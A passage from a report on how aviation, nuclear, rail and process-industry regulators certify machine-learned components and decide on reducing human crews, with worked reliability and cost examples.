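EASA has not yet turned these steps into binding rules. Its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, appeared on 10 November 2025 and responds to the EU's AI Act with what EASA calls detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, the proposal covers Levels 1 and 2, and supervised and unsupervised learning (in which a model learns patterns from data without known answers).

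The proposal leaves reinforcement learning for later, so even the draft rules would not cover the controller at ENEOS's distillation column if it were used in an aircraft.

Public comments on the proposal closed in March 2026, and EASA had still not responded to them in September, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026). After considering the comments, EASA can issue specifications and guidance itself, but it has to send changes to EU regulations to the European Commission.

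A second proposal, planned for 2026, would adapt the general framework to particular fields. It had not appeared by September, and apparently not by early December either. EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the terms of reference for the work, lists 17 regulations and regulatory frameworks to amend, including those for aircraft design, crew licensing, drones, air traffic control and aerodromes. Until the second proposal takes effect, the first will be a general standard with few links to the rules that applicants follow in each field.

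The proposed Issue 03 of EASA's Concept Paper, the agency's technical guidance on AI, covers reinforcement learning and Level 3 AI. EASA (2026) published it in June and took comments until 12 August. The draft also covers symbolic AI, which reasons from explicit rules and facts, and operations in which the human user is remote or absent. A company that wanted to certify a pilotless landing system trained by reinforcement learning would therefore have draft guidance but no proposed rule to follow.

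EASA can still approve a learned component without new rules by setting special conditions, which are extra requirements for a particular design. It bases these conditions on the Concept Paper. The first applicants are already using this route. It lets EASA learn from real projects, but applicants know less in advance about what the agency will require.

### The FAA's case-by-case route

The FAA began by handling learned components project by project rather than under a general framework. A developer and the agency settle unusual technical questions in an issue paper, which records how the developer will show compliance. The agency's 2024 roadmap on AI safety kept this approach. It called for working within existing rules where possible, starting with low-criticality functions, and holding designers responsible for what their systems do.

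The roadmap also distinguished "learned" AI, meaning frozen models, from "learning" AI, which keeps adapting in service. The FAA's first approvals will cover only frozen models. If a thousand landing aids kept learning from their own flights, each would soon be a different model, and the evidence used for the approval might not apply to any of them. A manufacturer can still use data from service to train an improved version, but it has to justify the new version before installing it.

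As of December 2026, the FAA does not seem to have replaced the roadmap with general rules for airborne AI. *Technical Discipline*, an FAA page on the agency's machine-learning research, says the safety of such systems "cannot rely on traditional aviation design assurance". *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a three-year research project, still describes uncertainty about how to certify these systems with confidence.

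The agency has been more specific about the evidence it wants. In meetings with industry, it listed six things to establish about a trained model:

- its precision;
- its behaviour inside and outside the operating domain;
- its expected error;
- the statistical confidence in its output;
- its sensitivity to small changes in the input;
- the completeness of the data.

The developer turns these into requirements and then provides evidence from the installed system. For the landing aid, one requirement might be that a 10 per cent change in image brightness moves the guidance by no more than 0.1 degrees. This is easier to test than a requirement to be "robust", and a reviewer can repeat the test.

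### A joint standard, still in draft

The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE set up a joint committee in 2019 to write a counterpart to DO-178C for machine learning. The standard, called ARP6983 in the US and ED-324 in Europe, uses the W-shaped process and treats the model and the processing of its inputs and outputs as one unit. The developer has to check that the unit still performs properly after integration into the larger system, because testing the software and hardware separately cannot establish this.

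The first edition of the standard will cover only assurance levels C and D, because the committee could not agree on guidance for A and B. It is also late. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), an August briefing for the FAA, gave a publication target of June 2026. In late October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the working group's page, still listed a draft, with a new target of 31 December. The group plans to publish a separate analysis in June 2027 of what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning.

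EASA worries that the standard will come too late for its own rules, and insists that it also cover equipment for air traffic management. The FAA thinks the draft focuses too much on the development process and not enough on the finished model.

The FAA has a point, because a team can document its data and training perfectly and still end up with a network that misses runways when the sun is low. But testing the finished model has limits too, judging by the hours in the table for levels A and B. Regulators will probably need both kinds of evidence, and at the higher levels perhaps also a mathematical proof or an independent safeguard.

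### What regulators have accepted so far

The best-documented US case is Recommended Cruise Level, a function that the avionics manufacturer Collins Aerospace developed to suggest the best altitude to the pilot. It uses a small neural network in place of an algorithm that needs much more computing. Collins and the FAA chose the function as a trial because it has a low assurance level (D) and the pilot makes every decision.

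Collins first sent the FAA a paper describing the network, its operating domain, its training data and its test results. The two then agreed on how to demonstrate compliance, and the FAA recorded the method in an approved issue paper that applies to several equipment standards. This is progress, but an agreed method does not establish how the function performs in service. Bezzecchi and colleagues, who describe the case, include a Collins employee.

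It is also an unusually easy case. The older algorithm can supply a correct answer for any test flight, much as the original tables do for the collision-avoidance networks. A bad suggestion mostly wastes fuel, and air traffic control normally has to clear an altitude change anyway. The landing aid has neither advantage. Someone must measure the aircraft's true position on every test approach, and an error has consequences within seconds.

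In Europe, several manufacturers have applied to EASA under special conditions. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected the first formal approvals by the end of 2025, but EASA's September 2026 account of its AI work mentions none. Companies continue to demonstrate new systems. Ryan reports that EASA chose ten finalists from 50 entries for a competition at its AI conference that month. Being a finalist is not a step towards certification. One finalist was FOR-DEC AI, which helps crews compare options and identify uncertainty. Its developer, Kairós Aeroespacial, says the pilot still makes the decisions, so it would probably be a Level 1 application.

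Impressive demonstrations can also involve very few trials. In 2020 Airbus completed a project in which an A350 test aircraft taxied, took off and landed automatically using cameras and image recognition. Of the programme's more than 500 flights, about 450 collected video and only six tested the automatic functions, with five take-offs and landings per flight. Even if all 30 landings were faultless, the failure rate could still be as high as 10 per cent per landing under the 3/n rule. The project showed that the technology could work, but an airline would need a much stronger result.

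### Cost and delay

Manufacturers complain mainly that the FAA and EASA may require different evidence for the same product. Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins, argue that duplicated certification would raise costs so much that companies would probably give up on machine learning in aircraft. They offer no figures, and their employers would benefit from simpler approval.

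Seeking approval from two regulators need not double the cost of flight tests for the landing aid, because both could accept the same data. At six approaches an hour, 3,000 approaches take 500 flight hours, which would cost $250,000 if a light aircraft with its crew costs $500 an hour. The extra cost would come mostly from engineers preparing two sets of arguments, and from new tests wherever the requirements differ. That cost would be far higher per unit for a company that expects to sell 100 units than for one that expects to sell 10,000.

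Delaying approval may also lead to avoidable deaths. Bezzecchi and colleagues mention helicopter systems that could find casualties in difficult conditions or detect unforeseen obstacles. This is a serious argument for starting with such uses, especially where the crew would otherwise have no aid. It is a weaker argument for requiring less evidence, because the benefit depends on the system working, and a crew could become less careful when using a detector that misses obstacles.

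EASA says the work should be proportionate to the risk and to how far people rely on the AI. For example, a company may not need to qualify an AI tool if someone independently checks all its output. But EASA also says that introducing AI cannot lower safety expectations. To reduce duplication, the FAA and EASA have promised to make full use of their agreement to recognise each other's findings. *FAA, EASA To Streamline Advanced Aviation Approvals* (Ryan, 2026) reports that in June 2026 they added regular leadership reviews of certification routes and flight-deck automation. Bezzecchi and colleagues also want joint pilot projects and published guidance for common uses, which would let later applicants reuse what the first ones worked out.

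The US Congress may push the FAA to move faster. In August 2026 it was considering the bipartisan Aviation Innovation and Global Competitiveness Act. *Congress Seeks to Streamline Advanced Air Mobility Certification* (Inman, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) explains that the bill is mainly about air taxis and similar aircraft, but would also make the FAA publish a plan to improve its issue papers. Under the bill text (U.S. Congress), the plan would have to cover how far an industry standard can be used to demonstrate compliance in each project. This would do little for learned components until the joint standard is finished, and at first it would help only those at assurance levels C and D.

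## Getting a learned component approved in nuclear, rail and process plants

Nuclear power, railways and process plants have no equivalent of EASA's step-by-step guidance for trained models. Nuclear regulators apply their general safety rules to each case. European railways follow standards designed for hand-coded software, and a process plant can often install a learned controller without outside approval.

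### The NRC's search for gaps in its rules

In June 2023 the NRC started checking whether its rules could accommodate AI. Its October 2024 report covered the regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides, which describe methods the agency accepts for meeting the regulations. The NRC calls the framework "generally sufficient", with some areas that need clarification.

The contractor, the Southwest Research Institute, found potential gaps in 71 guides and sorted them into eight categories, which Nuclear Engineering International describes. The largest category concerns periodic testing and monitoring, where the guides imply that a technician does the work. Guides on special computations do not explain how to evaluate a computation done by a trained model. Others explain how to keep a control room's air breathable, which matters less if the room is unstaffed. Most of the regulations themselves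 require an action without specifying that a person must perform it.

A US applicant therefore faces few outright prohibitions but has little indication of how much evidence is enough. Dennis (2025) acknowledged in an NRC staff presentation, *AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group*, that without guidance both applicants and reviewers find it hard to judge whether an application is complete. The working group compared nine ways to respond and preferred options such as technical reports, interim staff guidance or a single regulatory guide on AI. Its least preferred options included writing new rules, relying on industry standards and changing nothing. The agency held its seventh AI workshop in September 2026, but in November it still described updates to its guidance as a possibility.

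US nuclear plants first decide for themselves whether a change needs the NRC's approval. One test is whether the change could make safety equipment malfunction with a result that the plant's safety analysis has not considered. A learned controller for a minor system far from the reactor might pass, but one that moves control rods almost certainly would not, so the plant would need a licence amendment.

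In 2000 the NRC set a precedent for a much more modest use when it accepted in principle that statistical models could compare a plant's sensors with one another to find the ones that need recalibrating. Plants still had to request an amendment and meet a list of conditions. Dennis cites the NRC's evaluation as useful for today's applications, but those models informed maintenance and did not control anything. Formal refusals of learned controllers are hard to find, probably because companies rarely file applications they expect to lose.

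### What three regulators agreed on

In September 2024 the NRC, the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission (CNSC) and Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) published *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*. The paper sorts uses of AI by how much the AI does alone and how much harm a failure could cause. It contains neither requirements nor guidance, and approval by one of the three regulators does not bind the others.

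| | A person can check the output first | The AI acts with little or no checking |
|---|---|---|
| Failure has little or no effect on safety | Most freedom to deploy | Less time to step in, so the model needs more upkeep |
| Failure could seriously affect safety | Thorough checking of every output, for example when AI helps design a safety system | The AI must work, or sturdier equipment must contain its failures |

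A use of AI that looks harmless in this table can still raise the risk. In one of the paper's examples, an AI system analyses maintenance data for a plant's turbine and recommends less maintenance. The turbine then trips more often, each trip can shut down the reactor, and the protection system has to act more often than its designers intended.

The three regulators also write that no method exists to quantify the failure probability of an AI component. They are right about rare events, such as a burst pipe, which are the main concern of a nuclear safety analysis. Those events are missing from nearly every operating record, and the 3/n rule covers only conditions that occurred during the run.

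The regulators therefore recommend using the simplest technology that will do the job and relying on conventional systems to keep the AI's outputs within a safe range, such as a mechanical stop on the water tank's valve. Where conventional equipment cannot contain a failure, they expect AI to be very hard to justify. They are more relaxed about a robot that handles radioactive material in a sealed glovebox, because reducing workers' radiation dose may far outweigh the risk that the robot damages the box.

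### Why reviewers prefer physics-based models

According to Nuclear Engineering International, the regulations call for physics-based models only for emergency core cooling and the fracture toughness of reactor components. Grosvenor and colleagues take the same assessment to mean that such models are expected in safety-significant roles generally. Their company sells software that gives a physics model the final decision, so they have a commercial interest in the broader reading. Which reading is correct determines whether an applicant using a learned model would break a rule or only have to persuade a sceptical reviewer.

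The water tank shows why a reviewer might be sceptical. If its base measures 4 square metres and 0.04 cubic metres more water flows in each second than flows out, the level rises by 1 centimetre a second. A physics-based model calculates this by dividing the surplus flow by the base area. If a new pump triples the surplus, the same division gives 3 centimetres a second. A network trained only on the old pump might predict 3 centimetres, 1.2 centimetres or a falling level, because nothing in its training requires its predictions to conserve water.

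Emergency cooling is a similar case. Nobody has measurements from a large pipe break in a full-size power reactor, so a network would have to learn mostly from simulations run by physics-based programs. The network could be faster than these programs, but it would inherit their errors and add its own.

The distinction between learned and physics-based models is not sharp. For example, engineers predict how radiation makes a reactor vessel brittle using formulas whose coefficients they fitted to tests on steel samples. A physics-based model can also leave out something important, but a reviewer can check it one term at a time and knows that it will conserve mass.

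A learned model can also work alongside a physics-based one. According to the American Nuclear Society's *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry*, a project of the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency suggested checking AI output against fixed rules or physics models, or using AI only as a second opinion. This limits what the AI can contribute, since operators who accept only the answers a physics model confirms gain speed or convenience but few new answers.

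### Slow approval before machine learning

Regulators were cautious about ordinary software long before anyone proposed using neural networks. They worried mainly about common-cause failure, in which one fault disables several supposedly independent pieces of equipment.

Suppose a protection system has four identical channels, and any two can shut the reactor down. The system fails only if at least three channels fail. If each channel fails independently once in 1,000 demands, the system fails about four times in a billion demands. Now suppose all four run the same software, and one demand in 10,000 triggers a fault that disables them all. The system becomes about 25,000 times more likely to fail, and adding more channels with the same software would not help.

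A 1993 NRC policy required applicants to analyse such faults and to provide a different means of performing any safety function that a fault could disable. Britain's Sizewell B reactor, which started up in 1995, has a computer-based protection system backed by a second system that uses no software. In the US, Duke Energy applied in January 2008 to install digital protection at its Oconee plant and waited two years for approval. The NRC relaxed its policy only in 2023, when it let applicants use risk assessments to justify alternatives to a second, different system.

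Getting new digital controls approved could take years even for a very small reactor. Purdue University began replacing the controls of PUR-1, which is limited to 12 kilowatts of heat, in 2012. It requested a licence amendment from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) in February 2017 and received it almost 26 months later, on 1 April 2019, although the controls contained no machine learning. These dates do not show how much of the wait was due to the NRC and how much to Purdue. Power Magazine's *Fully Digital Nuclear I&C Upgrade Gets ‘Unprecedented’ NRC License* reports that the NRC's focus in digital reviews included preventing inadvertent digital failures and keeping enough diversity in the plant.

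The agency did show some flexibility by accepting, for the first time, parts certified under German nuclear standards. PUR-1's supervisor, quoted by Purdue University (2019), saw the decision as a sign that the NRC was moving towards approval for large reactors. But a shared fault can do little harm at 12 kilowatts, so this is only weak evidence of how the NRC would treat the same equipment in a power station.

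Using different designs is the usual defence against systems failing together, but it is weaker for learned controllers. Two networks with different designs but the same training data may both fail in situations the data left out. CNSC, ONR and NRC warn that such a failure could also affect several reactor sites. Larger fleets lower the cost of autonomy per reactor, but they also expose more reactors to the same failure.

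### Britain's sandbox trials

In Britain, the company that runs a nuclear site writes the safety case, and the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) must agree to the most significant changes before they go ahead. ONR has also tried regulatory sandboxes, in which regulators and companies work through a proposed use together before anyone asks for permission.

The first, in 2023, covered the use of AI to operate a robotic glovebox and to help assess claims about structural integrity (ONR, *End-of-project dissemination event for AI regulatory sandboxing pilot*, 2023). The regulators concluded that there was little established good practice to judge AI against, according to World Nuclear News' *UK regulators consider application of AI in nuclear sector*.

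A second sandbox, which ran from September 2025 to March 2026, looked at models that read X-ray images of welds and models that sort radioactive waste (ONR, *Regulatory sandboxing*, 2026). All the models were frozen and had a single task. The participants drafted parts of a mock safety case around three claims: the company has defined well enough what the system must do, the system does it at the start, and the system will keep doing it.

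Weld inspection shows how hard the second claim can be to support. Nuclear manufacturers produce few bad welds, so a model has few examples of defects to learn from. Suppose a company has 10,000 weld images and one in 500 shows a defect. It has 20 defects in total and might keep ten for the final test. Even if the model finds all ten, it could still be missing up to 26 per cent of defects, at the usual 95 per cent confidence. The company could add artificial images of defects, but would have to show that they resemble real ones.

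ONR (2026) found no fundamental reason why the proposed uses would be incompatible with British rules, but stressed that this is not a formal regulatory position and that an independent team would decide on any real application. The project's stated aim was also to accelerate the use of AI, and in some cases other steps in the work would catch some of the model's mistakes. The project is good evidence that modest uses can fit the rules, but it provides little evidence about a controller that moves equipment. ONR also concluded that goal-based rules like Britain's accommodate AI better than prescriptive ones. That is plausible, but the project did not try the same cases under a prescriptive system.

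*Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), which ONR commissioned from the safety consultancy Adelard, is more cautious. It judges that an AI component cannot currently match the reliability of conventional software. A company might still justify using one if it lowers the overall risk, for example by keeping workers out of a contaminated building.

Adelard's *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026) recommends working first on systems with up to "limited control", where fixed limits and conventional monitors constrain the AI, before attempting full autonomy. It divides the work into three overlapping phases and places the nuclear industry early in phase 1, which identifies gaps. Regulators would accept the first low-integrity systems during phase 2, which lasts up to five years. Critical systems would follow in phase 3, which could take ten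 years.

The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) wrote in 2024 that Britain's civil nuclear sector had not used AI in any critical safety or security function. In 2026 it reported that there were still few examples of AI in operation anywhere, particularly in safety-related roles. ONR is finishing a handbook on running sandboxes and training more inspectors, but it has not issued binding rules for AI.

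### European rail software standards

Railway engineers give each safety function a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4, with the strictest failure targets at level 4. For many years, the European standard EN 50128 rated software development techniques for each level, from mandatory to "not recommended".

The 2011 edition rates "artificial intelligence – fault correction" as not recommended at every level from 1 to 4. The entry describes software that reasons about a fault and chooses a repair, an idea that predates modern neural networks, but engineers have often read it as applying to AI in general. A developer can still use such a technique after justifying it in writing. The developer must also persuade an independent assessor, and has no list of accepted alternatives to point to.

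EN 50716 replaced EN 50128 in 2023. It gives developers more freedom to work in repeated cycles, which suits machine learning, but does not provide a complete set of accepted methods for assuring a trained model. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues find that current standards do not fully address AI-specific problems, which makes compliance hard to assess. In the EU, an independent assessor reviews the safety evidence for a new train, and the EU Agency for Railways or a national authority authorises the vehicle. Neither can easily approve a trained model with so little in the standard to check it against.

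Lefebvre Renard and colleagues report that railways currently use AI only where safety does not depend on it. For instance, neural networks help predict when track circuits (which detect trains) and point machines (which move the rails at junctions) need maintenance. The models that do make safety-related decisions are readable ones, such as a 1991 expert system for interlocking, which prevents signallers from setting conflicting routes.

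### Obstacle detection for driverless trains

Unlike a driverless metro, a regional railway with level crossings cannot keep people and objects off all of its track, so a driverless train there needs a system to detect obstacles in place of the driver. Nobody can write rules for recognising a fallen tree from every angle, so obstacle detection is one of the strongest cases for machine learning in rail.

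Detecting a person on the track in time to stop is much harder at high speed. A train that brakes at 0.7 metres per second squared needs about 50 metres to stop from 30 kilometres an hour, but 1.4 kilometres from 160. At that distance, a person half a metre wide would span fewer than three pixels in an image 4,000 pixels across from a camera with a 30-degree field of view. A driver often could not see the person in time either. Developers therefore have to say whether the system should match an attentive driver or prevent nearly every collision, which may be impossible with any sensor on the train.

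The German research project safe.trAIn, which Siemens led, worked on a safety argument for driverless regional trains. One method from the project starts with a list of ways machine learning can go wrong, such as training data that leaves out certain weather. For each one, the developer sets a measurable requirement and collects evidence that the system meets it. The resulting argument is easier to review than a single accuracy figure, but it can miss problems that are not on the list.

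In a 2023 study of slow driverless freight trains, Mario Gleirscher, Anne Haxthausen and Jan Peleska calculated the chance that a system of three independent modules, each with two detection channels, would miss an obstacle. Under assumptions they considered reasonable, the hazard rate was acceptable for some uses.

A simpler version shows how much the failure rate depends on independence. Suppose a train meets an obstacle once in 1,000 hours, has three detectors that each miss one obstacle in 100, and stops if any of them reports one. If the misses are independent, all three detectors miss the same obstacle once in a million encounters. That is one dangerous failure per billion hours, which just meets the target for SIL 4. But if fog disables all three detectors in one encounter out of 1,000, the rate rises to about one per million hours, which only meets the target for SIL 1. Better detectors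 would hardly help unless they worked in fog.

The arrangement also triples the false alarms. If each of the three detectors raises one every 100 hours, a fleet of 50 trains running 15 hours a day would make about 22 unnecessary stops a day. A railway would be tempted to make the detectors less sensitive, and would then have to prove again that they miss few enough obstacles.

Lefebvre Renard and colleagues suggest robustness certificates as one source of evidence. For a given image, a certificate of size *c* guarantees that no change smaller than *c* can alter the network's output. If *c* is too small, the system can slow the train or refer the decision to a person. Certificates help against image noise and small deliberate manipulations. Fog or a person lying in an unusual position changes the image far more than a typical certificate covers, so the developer still needs to test those conditions.

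According to the same paper, railways do not use AI for safety-critical obstacle detection as of 2026. A developer could start with a slow train in a freight yard, where stopping distances are short and a fence keeps most people out, or use the detector to assist a driver who stays responsible. The second option is easier to approve, but the railway still has to pay the driver.

### Safety integrity levels in process plants

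Process plants follow IEC 61511, which applies the general standard IEC 61508 to their industry. For a protection function that acts no more than about once a year, the safety integrity level depends on how often the function fails when needed.

| Level | Chance of failing when needed | Reduction in risk |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 10 to 100 times |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 100 to 1,000 times |
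| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 to 10,000 times |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 to 100,000 times |

Suppose the company accepts one overflow of the water tank in 2,000 years and expects the controller to fail once in ten years. The protection function must then reduce the risk by a factor of 200, which requires SIL 2. If an overflow drain would handle nine out of ten failures, a factor of 20 is enough, which requires only SIL 1.

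A company that wants to put a learned model inside the protection function must show that the hardware is reliable enough and that the software was developed properly. IEC 61508 rates AI for fault correction as "not recommended" from SIL 2 upwards, and it provides no established way to show that a neural network meets its requirements. IEC 61511 requires a safety assessment involving at least one senior person from outside the design team. That person can work for the same company, although many manufacturers pay an outside body to certify their equipment.

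The international standards bodies ISO and IEC have started to fill the gap. Their 2024 technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469, is advisory. It separates AI that performs a safety function from AI that only affects one indirectly, for example by making the protection system act more often. It also distinguishes between models that existing standards can handle, models that need additional methods, and models for which no adequate methods exist. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues note that the report favours architectural safeguards and monitoring during operation. A more detailed specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, was still in development when they wrote.

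### The EU Machinery Regulation

Manufacturers can certify most machinery in the EU themselves. From 20 January 2027, a new EU regulation will require them to involve an independent organisation, known as a notified body, before selling a safety component with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning. The same applies to machines with such a system built in.

A camera that learns to recognise hands and stops an industrial mixer would be an obvious candidate. The manufacturer would have to keep the machine within its defined task and range of movement, and make it possible to correct its behaviour at any time. The system would also have to record data about its safety decisions, and that data would have to stay available for a year.

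The wording may not cover frozen models, which arguably do not evolve. The final text is narrower than the European Commission's 2021 proposal, which covered AI systems that ensure safety functions more generally. Manufacturers of frozen models should settle early with a notified body whether their models are covered. Exempting these models would leave a gap in the rules, because a model that does not evolve in service can still make dangerous errors.

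The regulation will have little effect on the controllers that process companies most want. A network that adjusts steam flow in a distillation column has no safety function as long as separate equipment provides the protection. The regulation also excludes most rail vehicles, and nuclear machinery whose failure could release radioactivity.

### When nobody outside has to approve

In the US, such a controller often has to pass only the company's own management-of-change review. In the EU, a site with large quantities of dangerous substances must also give the authorities a safety report, and update it if a change could significantly affect the risk of a major accident. The company is usually the first to judge whether a new controller requires that update.

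This freedom has clear benefits. At Yokkaichi, JSR and Yokogawa let the learned controller move the column's valves 17 months after starting their project. The NRC took longer than that to decide on PUR-1's conventional controls. The companies could also improve the controller or abandon the trial as they saw fit. A regulator with no experience of learned controllers might not have designed a better trial.

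The main danger is that the company may carry over the old controller's assumed failure rate without noticing. Safety analysts often assume that an ordinary control loop fails about once in ten years, and IEC 61511 lets them claim no better than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours, or about 11 years. But a learned controller has not been shown to achieve even that rate. After one year without a failure, its rate could still be as high as three a year, which is 30 times the usual assumption.

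For the tank with 200-fold protection, the expected time between overflows would then drop from 2,000 years to 67. The protection system would be unchanged, and its SIL certificate would still be valid. An internal reviewer who checks only that the protection is separate would miss this. The company can avoid the problem by using the measured bound in its analysis until it has collected enough data, and by adding another safeguard if the result is too high.

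### Comparing cost, speed and blind spots

| | Nuclear | Rail in the EU | Process plants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must agree | The regulator, for significant changes | An independent assessor and an authority | Often only the company |
| Pace so far | About two years or more for conventional digital systems | No learned safety functions in use | 17 months from project start to direct control at one column |
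| Largest cost | Evidence and delay | Evidence for which no standard exists | Trials and engineers' time |
| What it could miss | Safety gains from equipment that stays on the shelf | Hazards outside the prescribed methods | A controller that fails more often than the analysis assumes |

Delay can cost more than the review. Suppose the distillation column that would save $500,000 a year had to wait 26 months for approval. The company would lose about $1.1 million in savings. If reviewers spent 2,000 hours on the case at $300 an hour, roughly what the NRC charges, the review would add $600,000, for a total of about $1.7 million.

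Whether the review is worth its price depends on what an accident would cost. Suppose the column has the same protection as the tank, and the learned controller is bad enough to cause an accident every 67 years instead of every 2,000. If an accident costs $100 million, a review that finds the problem prevents an expected loss of about $1.45 million a year and pays for itself in 14 months. If an accident costs only $1 million, the review takes more than a century to pay for itself. An outside review therefore makes sense for a controller at a plant that could poison its neighbours, even if current rules leave the decision to the company, but not for one that can only spoil a batch.

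Slow approval also carries safety risks, because old equipment stays in service while the regulator decides. Until its upgrade, PUR-1 relied on vacuum tubes and hand-soldered wires from the 1960s. A nuclear regulator sees the risks of the new equipment in the application, but it may never receive a comparable analysis of the old equipment. ONR handles this better, because it expects companies to compare AI with the alternatives over the whole life of the plant.

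Sandboxes might shorten the wait, but they take a lot of staff time for what they produce. ONR's second one involved more than 20 people from ten organisations for seven months and ended without a decision on any application. ONR is considering whether industry could pay for future ones. If industry did pay, it would be more important that the people who judge an application are not those who helped to shape it.

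## Removing people from control rooms, train cabs and cockpits

A learned controller saves little in wages until a company cuts staff, and approval of the controller does not settle whether the company may do so. At its Yokkaichi plant, ENEOS Materials let a learned controller operate two valves but kept its operators. US freight railroads want to run trains without a conductor, but their case for doing so does not involve a learned controller.

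Removing an operator also requires different evidence from automating a task. The safety case for a water tank's controller covers how it moves the valve. It does not cover the other things the operator on shift does, such as noticing when a pump sounds wrong and opening the gate for the fire brigade. A reviewer therefore needs a separate list of everything the operator does, and of who or what will do it afterwards.

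### The errors nobody records

Regulators often judge a smaller crew by whether it provides an equivalent level of safety, meaning that the new arrangement must be at least as safe as the one it replaces. Comparing accident records is an incomplete way to check this, because the records leave out almost all the errors that a colleague caught before they caused an accident.

Suppose an airline's two-pilot crews leave one serious error uncorrected every 2,000 flights. Very different crews could produce that record:

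| | Errors by the flying pilot | Share the colleague catches | Uncorrected errors | Uncorrected errors without the colleague |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline A | 1 in 100 flights | 95% | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Airline B | 1 in 1,000 flights | 50% | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

Removing the second pilot would make uncorrected errors 20 times as common at airline A but only twice as common at airline B. No one can distinguish the two airlines by looking at the accident record.

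Some airlines collect better data by putting trained observers in the cockpit on ordinary flights. These audits have typically found at least one crew error on about four flights in five, and the observers note whether anyone caught it. However, the audits cover only two-pilot crews. A pilot flying alone might take more care, or make fewer mistakes because nobody is talking. An airline seeking permission for single-pilot flights would have to run such flights to find out.

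Simulators avoid that problem, but errors may be too rare to appear in a simulator trial. At one uncorrected error in 2,000 flights, 200 simulated flights would probably produce none, with either crew. Researchers therefore make the flights harder and measure workload, reaction times and missed warnings. They then have to infer accident rates from those results, which is usually the weakest part of the case.

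### Reactor crews

A table in section 50.54(m) of the NRC's rules sets the minimum crew for existing US reactors. A site with one operating reactor needs two senior operators and two operators on every shift. At about $890,000 a year for each round-the-clock post, those four posts cost about $3.6 million. That adds about 45 cents per megawatt-hour at a 1,000-megawatt reactor but about $69 at a 6-megawatt one, which helps explain why microreactor companies are the ones asking for a different rule.

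The table also stops at three reactors. NuScale, an American company, designed a plant in which up to 12 small reactors share a control room. In 2021 the NRC departed from the table and accepted NuScale's plan for three licensed operators, after the company had tested the proposed crew on simulated upsets at several reactors at once. But the agency had not settled on a general alternative. In February 2026 its *Advanced Reactor Operator Licensing* still listed alternatives to the minimum among the issues that advanced reactors would raise.

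Part 53, the optional licensing route for new reactors, took effect on 29 April 2026, according to the American Nuclear Society. It replaces the fixed staffing number with a test of the plant's design. According to the law firm Perkins Coie, a plant is a "self-reliant-mitigation facility" if it meets the safety criteria without relying on human action to deal with an accident. Any other plant is "interaction-dependent".

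The applicant works through each accident in its safety analysis, assuming that nobody intervenes. For example, the coolant pumps might stop. The fuel then heats up, the chain reaction dies away, and the remaining heat escapes through the vessel wall. The plant passes only if every analysed accident ends within the limits this way, so it fails if even one requires somebody to close a valve within two hours.

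A plant that passes the screening can use generally licensed reactor operators, who need no individual NRC licence because a general licence covers anyone who completes the company's programme. NRC staff wrote in 2025 that the agency also planned to let the screening inform reviews under the older Parts 50 and 52, including reviews of requests for exemptions from the staffing table.

### Part 57 and the empty site

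The proposed Part 57 would divide microreactors in a similar way, based on whether anyone must act to keep radiation doses within a limit. The NRC calls the two classes operator-dependent and operator-independent.

| | Operator-dependent | Operator-independent |
|---|---|---|
| Operator's licence | Individual, from the NRC | General |
| Training programme | Needs NRC approval | Open to NRC inspection, but needs no approval |
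| Examinations | The NRC approves the methods and makes each licensing decision | The NRC approves the methods, and the company examines its own staff |
| Medical examination | Required | Not required |

Neither class would have a fixed minimum crew. The company would propose a staffing plan, support it with studies of what the staff have to do, and get the NRC's approval. The plan would become part of the operating licence, so the company would have to apply for an amendment before cutting any more posts. Operators would also have to be able to shut the reactor down immediately. Part 57 would allow outside signals, such as those from the grid, to change a reactor's output automatically if suitable safeguards were in place.

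The law firm Pillsbury (2026) expects that one licensed operator could oversee several reactors in a fleet. According to Orrick's *NRC Proposes New Framework to Enable High-Volume Microreactor Deployment* (2026), the NRC declined to create a single general licence for a whole fleet because it concluded that the Atomic Energy Act does not allow one. Each reactor would still need its own licensing decision, although later decisions could reuse most of the first review.

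A good argument for removing on-site operators is that, if no analysed accident needs them, they add little protection against those accidents and may make them worse. At Three Mile Island in 1979, operators misread the state of the reactor and cut back the emergency cooling that had started automatically.

The difficulty is with accidents that nobody analysed. The NRC accepts that it cannot predict every scenario, so it would let operators depart from the licence conditions in an emergency, even at an operator-independent plant. But an operator 1,000 kilometres away can use only the sensors and controls that the designers thought to provide, while someone at the site can also look through a window or fetch a hose. *Part 57*, from the Breakthrough Institute, a think tank, argues that the proposal's assumptions about remote and autonomous operation will help determine whether it matches regulation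 to risk or just creates new boundary problems.

On-site staff also have duties that have little to do with running the reactor. Reactor sites traditionally have a five-person fire brigade, and several companies have asked the NRC to accept a smaller one. Where nobody is on site, the proposal would require some operators to count their more highly enriched uranium every six months instead of every twelve, to check that none is missing. Pillsbury notes that the NRC would also rely on periodic inspections rather than resident inspectors. A site could therefore lose the company's staff and the regulator's at the same time. Reviewers should assess the two losses together, because each group might have noticed problems the other missed.

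The NRC estimates that Part 57 as a whole would save the agency and the industry $3.8 billion with future savings discounted at 7 per cent a year, or $11.8 billion at 3 per cent. The large gap suggests that much of the saving would come far in the future, and the total depends on companies building many reactors.

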